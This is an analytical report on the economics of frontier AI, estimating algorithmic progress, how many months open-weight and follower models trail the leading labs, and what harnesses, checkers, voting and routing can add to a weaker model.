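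The regression counts only the operations that produced the model. A lab uses far more compute than that on experiments, failed runs and synthetic training data, and the methods it finds this way appear in the statistics as algorithmic progress. This is why Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A firm could match the compute of Anthropic's final run and still fall behind because it lacked the compute for the experiments that made that run efficient. Compute for experiments could be even more valuable depending on how much of this research AI now does itself.

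*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found a more even split between compute and methods. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It estimates both from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. On these figures, methods account for a bit more than half of the progress.

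For this, Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with compute within families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them largely avoids mistaking the effect of better methods for the effect of more compute. But only three families had enough data, and they gave different estimates. The gain from methods alone could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would be between about a fifth and nine tenths of the total yearly gain.

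OpenAI's recent history shows why outsiders struggle to separate the effects of compute from those of better methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated to several larger runs in quick succession. If that is right, better methods and more compute arrived together, and only OpenAI has the data to separate their effects. 机器之心 reports that the capability index sped up much less, so a sudden fall in loss may not give a lab an equally large advantage in finished products.

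Methods also seem to take time to spread, even between rich labs. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled around the introduction of its reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both jumps came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of a method it already knew existed. A firm with less compute for experiments could take longer.

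### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

A firm that doesn't need the best model can wait for methods to improve. From the same data, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. They divide the yearly gain from methods (0.297 units) by the gain per unit of the natural logarithm of compute (0.168 units), then take the exponential of the result, which is about 6. Because results differ between the Llama families, the estimated yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

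*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues for a faster rate. It distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something a leader has already done. For each of several capability levels, it tracks how the training compute needed to reach that level falls over time. The median fall across levels is 16-fold per year. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

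A natural objection is that outliers can distort this method's results. Suppose the first model to reach some level uses ten times as much compute as it needed. A year later, an efficient firm reaches the same level with a tenth of what good practice used to require. The compute has fallen 100-fold, but methods have improved only tenfold. xAI's Grok models are the suspected wasteful starting points. A fairly good reply in the discussion under the post is that three levels without such models still show falls of 16- to 26-fold a year. That supports the median but not the headline figure of 60. The same discussion gives other reasons to think the catch-up rate is an overestimate. Catch-up can also include distillation from the leader's model, which Ho and colleagues exclude by dropping distilled models from their data.

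The rates translate into very different waits for a follower whose compute stays at a tenth or a hundredth of what the leader used.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Estimate | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI's earlier figure, a halving every eight months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 31 months |
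| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, headline | 7 months | 13 months |

A follower whose own compute triples every year would wait less. At the sixfold rate, a follower starting with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about 10 months instead of 15. The leader will have trained something better by then, so these waits matter most to a firm whose customers need a fixed level of capability, as with the trade claims at Unilever. All these figures assume that the follower can get the better methods, which is doubtful unless developers publish them.

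### Methods that help large developers more

The calculation in the table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also assume this, because they lack the data to test it, but it appears to be false for the most important methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a separate paper from the study of harnesses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises their experiments on the transformer and the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. At about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute. At 10¹⁷ operations, it was equivalent to using 28 times as much, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

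Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew about 2.2 times for every tenfold increase in compute. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both switch from LSTMs to transformers, both improve, but the leader improves more. To reproduce the new gap with LSTMs, the leader would need about 22 times the follower's compute instead of 10. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and on this arithmetic even a freely available method can increase the advantage of the firms with the most chips. The experiments used tiny models, so the exact rate may not hold for frontier runs a hundred million times larger.

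The other large historical gain came from the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which developers adopted in 2022, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Under the old rule, developers made their models too large for the amount of data they used. This error grew with the size of the run, so correcting it saved the largest developers the most compute.

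Scale also affects who can discover a method. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design called mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A firm able to run only the smaller test might reasonably decide not to pursue the idea.

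If many methods worked this way, the payoff from compute should have grown over time in the data on 809 models. Mertens and colleagues found that β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so their data neither confirm the pattern nor rule it out.

Better data may be a more promising route for a firm with few chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were worth 12 times the compute, against 3.7 times for better recipes. If the two gains multiply, they total about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. That is far below the sixfold estimate, as one would expect if some recipes help only in larger runs or if the labs keep their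 best methods private. For the same reasons, the experiment probably understates what recipes contribute at the frontier. Still, a firm doesn't need an enormous cluster to clean and select text well. A platform company may also have useful data that nobody else can get, although Patel and Han used only public text, tested their models on fairly easy questions, and didn't measure what private business records would add.

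## Measurements: how far the followers are behind

Test scores show how far apart models are, whatever mix of compute and methods produced them. The most useful scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive, which can move a model's score by a point or two between publications.

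### Who leads, and by how much

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

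Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have held the record since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic set one. The margins were often small. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, beating GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval around each score was about six points wide.

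The same list shows how many companies were close behind at the start of August 2026. Each lag below is the time between the day the leading model first reached that company's best score and August 2.

| Company | Best model | ECI | Leader first reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | – | within the margin of error |
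| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | March 5, 2026 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | March 5, 2026 | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | December 11, 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 154.4 | December 11, 2025 | 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | December 11, 2025 | 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | December 11, 2025 | 8 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | November 18, 2025 | 8 months |

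Two companies were level at the top, two Chinese companies were about five months behind, and five more were within nine months. Google's place in the middle has a lot to do with timing. Its best model dated from February, and it had since released only smaller models, most of them in its Flash series. On this measure, a company about to release a new model would look just as far behind as one that no longer knew how to improve its models.

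### How to compute a lag

Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came out on July 16, 2026 and scores 157.3. The record first passed that score on March 5, when GPT-5.4 Pro raised it from February's 156.2 to 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days behind at release.

Epoch AI usually uses a more lenient test of whether a follower has caught up. It repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repeats. Kimi K3 would probably count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, because it was only 1.2 points behind, well within the margin of error. Its lag would then be measured from April 23, when GPT-5.4 Pro lost the record, and would shrink from 133 days to 84.

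Both versions look backward, measuring how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. Knowing when today's best model will have a cheap equivalent requires the forward-looking gap, the time until a follower matches that model, which nobody can measure until it happens. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. Unless another open-weight model matched Fable 5 sooner, the wait for an open equivalent was 148 days. The backward-looking lag on November 4 was only 64 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had also caught up with the newer Fable 5.1.

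A lag measured in months can also hide a change in the gap in ECI points. The ECI record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. It then rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, roughly double that pace. A follower that stays four months behind is about 5 points behind at the old pace and about 9 at the new one.

### Estimates for open-weight models

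Most published estimates concern open-weight models, the substitutes a platform company could run without any lab's permission. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of these models had trailed the leaders by three months on average, or about 7 points. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points.

At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of about seven months, which is longer than the four-month average. Most of the difference comes from the generous test used to calculate that average. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for the same period rose to six months.

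Several groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity, where governments care most about it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed like a Claude model from February 2026 on short, narrow tasks, and like one from November 2025 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 matched the February Claude model in cybersecurity but overall matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

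Later results are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, comparable to an Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. Neither model completed the hardest range, so that range doesn't show which is more capable.

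*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different general scale, the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The longest estimated lag comes from a spring 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score, with scores usually set five percentage points apart. Across about 110 such intervals, the lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

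| Date | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| July 2026 | UK government cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | US government tests, overall | 6 months |
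| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| December 2026 | UK government cyber ranges | 5 months |

To recover its training cost, the lab in the earlier payback example needed a lead of six and two-thirds months, which falls inside this range. But that lab had no equally strong rival. Fable 5.2 had a rival of about equal strength within days, so OpenAI probably limits what Anthropic can charge more than any open-weight model does.

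### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Raschka reports how far several open-weight models lagged on the day their weights were released, and anyone can repeat the calculation on the ECI using Epoch AI's list. The comparison for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as planned.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on the ECI |
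|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |

On the Progress Index, Moonshot in 2026 was closer to the leaders than DeepSeek had been in early 2025, but on the ECI it was four times as far behind. A single release is weak evidence of a trend, because a small difference in score can greatly change the measured lag. Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o by 0.2 points on the ECI, and if it had scored slightly lower, its lag would have been 71 days on both scales.

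A more systematic problem is that developers can tune their models to public tests, either on purpose or by failing to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would explain why the gap doubles on private questions. If so, the larger figure is closer to the truth. The gap on customers' real work may be even larger, because leading labs see more of that work and depend less on benchmark scores for attention.

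Private benchmarks also have flaws, so the estimate of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold by luck.

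All these estimates measure the lag from the date a lab releases a model. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Anthropic had with the restricted Mythos Preview. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before release, a follower who is five months behind the product is eight months behind the lab. The five-month figure is still the right one for a business choosing between products, but the eight-month figure is the right one for judging which developers set the limit of what AI can do.

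### Who has the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI outspent them by even more. Like the leading labs, both Chinese companies use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

The difference in final training runs is also large, although the figures for closed models are speculative.

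| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. That is faster than any of the catch-up rates in the previous section, even the contested 60-fold one. However, the compute estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong, the remaining two-point gap still matters, and Moonshot may have had help from the leaders' own models. By contrast, xAI used roughly 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5 and got a slightly lower score.

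A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a follower can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips.

Platform companies have plenty of compute. Epoch AI describes the American cloud companies' data-center construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at their peaks, and the frontier labs rent much of their capacity from these companies. Yet most platform companies have not reached the frontier so far. Amazon's Ergo was six months behind in December, twice as far behind as a model from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips. As of early August, Microsoft's latest model in Epoch AI's list was Phi-4, a small model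 from December 2024 that scored 131. Microsoft has since announced more capable models, but it should have had one much earlier if compute were the only obstacle.

### How followers catch up with less

A follower can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, hire the people who know them, or train on the leaders' models. Epoch AI analyzed whether each of these helps companies with little compute more than companies with a lot. If both gain equally, the gap between them stays the same.

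Followers don't obviously have an advantage in inventing new methods. DeepSeek has published methods that save a lot of compute, and a company with few chips has good reason to look for them. But the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too, and testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute. The biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Followers catch up faster by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, other labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still has to work out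 the details and then run its own training, which might take three months.

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading labs, and the leading labs pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation is the route that most clearly favors followers. DeepSeek showed this by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the output of its R1 model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

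Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Distillation requires little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. It can't easily replace reinforcement learning, and a distilled model may do well on benchmarks but badly elsewhere.

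A follower can also improve a model it has already pretrained. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after pretraining. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and it became the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. DeepSeek improved V4 Flash in the same way, and the July version scored five points higher on the ECI than the company's V4-Pro had in April. For a company that can't afford frequent pretraining runs, more post-training is probably the cheapest way to keep up.

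### What could slow them down

Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American chips, but many have rented them in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

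*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Suppose each release is three months behind the frontier when it appears. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. With one release a year, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. This assumes that new models would still be only three months behind at release, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips for experiments.

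American followers would not face the same limit. On Raschka's figures, if every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, the best remaining open-weight model would be about six months behind instead of three. A platform company that relies on open-weight models as a substitute would still have one, though a worse one.

Leading labs could slow followers by blocking distillation or keeping their best models for selected customers. They could also pull ahead by closing the loop, which Epoch AI expects to matter more within a few years. Open-weight developers may also stop releasing their weights. In April 2026, Epoch AI pointed to signs that Alibaba was favoring closed releases, and Meta, once the strongest advocate of open weights, was moving the same way. If both kept their best models closed, open-weight models would fall further behind even though neither company had become less capable.

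### Does the gap move in cycles?

SemiAnalysis compares open and closed models era by era and finds that open models repeatedly close a gap just as closed models open another. Its composite score covers four benchmarks, with the best result of each era on each benchmark set to 100. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap in July 2024, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, 94.1 to 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models.

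The ECI scores show the same movement.

| Date | Best model | Best open-weight model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | 1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Phi-4 | 12 |
| January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 7 |
| July 2025 | o3-pro | Qwen3 Thinking | 3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2.6 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

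The first widening fits the idea that each new training method opens a gap. OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the gap grew from 1 point to 12 in about three months, and DeepSeek closed most of it a month later with the same kind of method. The second widening fits less well because it built up over almost a year, long after open-weight developers had learned to train reasoning models. Growing differences in compute may explain it better. Some of the movement in the gap would also appear without new methods, because leaders and followers release models on different days.

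This makes straight-line forecasts unreliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index to zero and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, expects closed labs to pull ahead next through reinforcement learning on feedback from people using their products. An open-weight developer gets little of this feedback when its users run the model on their own machines. A platform company with its own model and hundreds of millions of users could collect plenty.

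## Calculation: what software around a model can add, and its limits

A company that builds on the best open-weight model starts several months behind the leaders. Better software around the model can close some of that gap, and a simple probability calculation gives a reasonable estimate of how much.

### Tools and what the model reads

Tools let a model obtain facts that its parameters don't contain. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. A simple harness ran two searches, but the second only restated the question. The model never received the article about the producer in 128 attempts, so retrying would not have helped. When a revised harness used the second search to look up a name from the first results, the same small model answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts.

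The harness also determines how much of its earlier work the model rereads at each step. A simple harness resends the whole record every time. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total amount reread then grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds m tokens, k steps involve rereading about mk(k − 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 20-step task involves rereading 380,000 tokens and a 100-step task 9.9 million, or 26 times as many for five times the steps. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the usual price for an opening stretch of input they have already processed, so a harness that keeps the opening unchanged avoids most of this cost.

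Shortening the record saves more but can lose something the model needs later. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added automatic shortening to a programming harness, which cut input by more than half but lowered scores by four to five points. But a long record can also do harm if it is full of mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in the record and found that models without reasoning then made more errors. Reasoning models were not affected, so clearing out failed attempts probably helps older and simpler models most.

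### Dividing the work

A harness can split a task among separate agents, each a model that works in steps with its own instructions. One might plan, several might do the work, and another might check it. Each agent has less text to process, but may lack information that another agent has.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 configurations, holding tools and computing budgets equal. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning game where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, though this threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explains little more than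 a third of the variation. Much of a coordinator's value came from catching mistakes. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

If a model solves a task with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the system succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2, ten attempts raise the success rate from 20% to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, at up to ten times the cost of a single attempt.

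This assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the 20% is an average, and that the model has a 50% chance per attempt on 40% of tasks and no chance on the rest. Ten attempts then solve almost all of the first group and none of the second. The system succeeds on about 40% of tasks, and even a thousand attempts would not take it above that.

Real tasks lie somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small Llama model solved 27% of 128 competition mathematics problems on an average attempt. The measured success rates imply that ten attempts would solve 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. With thousands of attempts, at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems. But the right answer still has to be identified, and choosing the most common answer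 got only about 43% of the problems right, however many attempts the model made. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the study that produced these attempts, found that every method it tested for choosing an answer stopped improving before 100 attempts.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers therefore limits the whole system. Say it accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and Iyengar shows that N attempts produce a correct final answer with probability

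(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can't exceed tp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With p = 0.2 and a checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the limit is 0.2/0.28, or 71%. Ten attempts already reach 69%. Accepting only 1% of wrong answers would raise the limit to 96%, so after ten attempts money is better spent on improving the checker than on more attempts.

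A stronger model that is right on its first attempt 75% of the time beats this weaker model, no matter how many attempts the weaker one gets. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reached the same conclusion for programs checked by tests, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Better models can also be harder to check. Iyengar found that, on one set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. So even if Microsoft can switch models in its security system with one configuration change, it would still need to remeasure how often its checks are wrong.

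### False alarms

A checker's errors matter much more when the thing being searched for is rare. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions, or named blocks of code, have a security flaw. A model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. One pass finds 9 real flaws and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one report in fifty is right.

| Rule for reporting a function | Real flaws reported | False alarms |
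|---|---|---|
| One pass flags it | 9 | 500 |
| At least two of three independent passes flag it | 10 | 72 |
| All three independent passes flag it | 7 | 1 |

The strictest rule keeps 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7 real flaws and 9,990 × 0.05³ ≈ 1 false alarm. The two extra passes add only about 5% to the number of checks, because the second examines only the 509 or so functions that the first flagged, and the third only about 33.

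These figures depend heavily on the passes being independent. Suppose 100 of the 500 false alarms come from functions that look flawed to this model every time, perhaps because they rely on a safety check elsewhere in the program. Three passes then leave about 101 false alarms instead of 1. A fourth pass won't remove those 100, but a different model might, or a test that runs the code to see whether the flaw is real.

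### Why different models help less than expected

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A panel of k models is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

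Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. However, shared errors also appear on questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

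Choosing models that differ from each other helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but at most 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. Iyengar calculated that mixing two models would add 5 points on mathematics if they failed independently, but measured a gain of only 1.6 points.

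*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to fail together more often than models from different developers. This favors a platform company that can combine rival labs' models over a lab that uses only its own. The paper also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the strongest models gain the least from being combined with each other.

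Letting the models argue doesn't obviously solve this. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a simple vote. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one copy was right 72% of the time, the best form of debate reached 74%, and the vote reached 77%. The paper also proves that, under its model of debate, an agent's expected confidence in the right answer stays the same from round to round, although some agents change their minds for the better and others for the worse. Giving right answers more influence than wrong ones improved debate, but in practice that requires a checker that can tell which answers are right.

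### Sending easy cases to cheap models

A router chooses a model for each case in advance. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if a checker rejects the answer.

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent a case and gets 80% right, while a strong one costs 10 cents and gets 95% right, including everything the cheap one gets right. With a perfect and free checker, a cascade sends the strong model only the fifth of cases that the cheap one gets wrong, so it gets 95% right at 3 cents a case. If the checker instead accepts half of the cheap model's wrong answers, the cost falls to 2 cents but accuracy falls to 87.5%, so comparing checkers on cost alone would favor the worse one.

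Measured savings vary a lot. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that FrugalGPT, an early cascade, matched GPT-4 on one benchmark at a fifth of the cost. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a system that predicted from a small model's internal state whether that model would succeed. The system matched a larger model on mathematics at 17% lower cost.

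Choosing among models has worked less well for improving answers than for reducing cost. A system that picks one model's answer cannot succeed where every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that all of them got wrong, which limits any such system to about 95%. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The first router that Chen trained achieved about a tenth of that possible gain, which was within the margin of error of zero, and three more sophisticated routers achieved none. One of these, a language model given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best overall model.

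The limit doesn't apply to systems in which models run tests or build on each other's partial work. Plain routing and cascades, though, mainly affect revenue. The cascade in the example gets no more cases right than the strong model alone, but the lab that sells the strong model loses four fifths of the cases.

### Long tasks

A task of n steps, each with reliability p, succeeds with probability pⁿ if any error makes the whole task fail. A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to calculate the longest task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small differences between models on short tests can therefore become very large on long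 tasks.

A check at each step has a similar effect. Suppose a checker catches four fifths of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries until a step passes. The 95% model then gets each step right with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2), or about 99%. Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 81%, about what the better model achieves without a check. With the same check, the better model reaches 96%.

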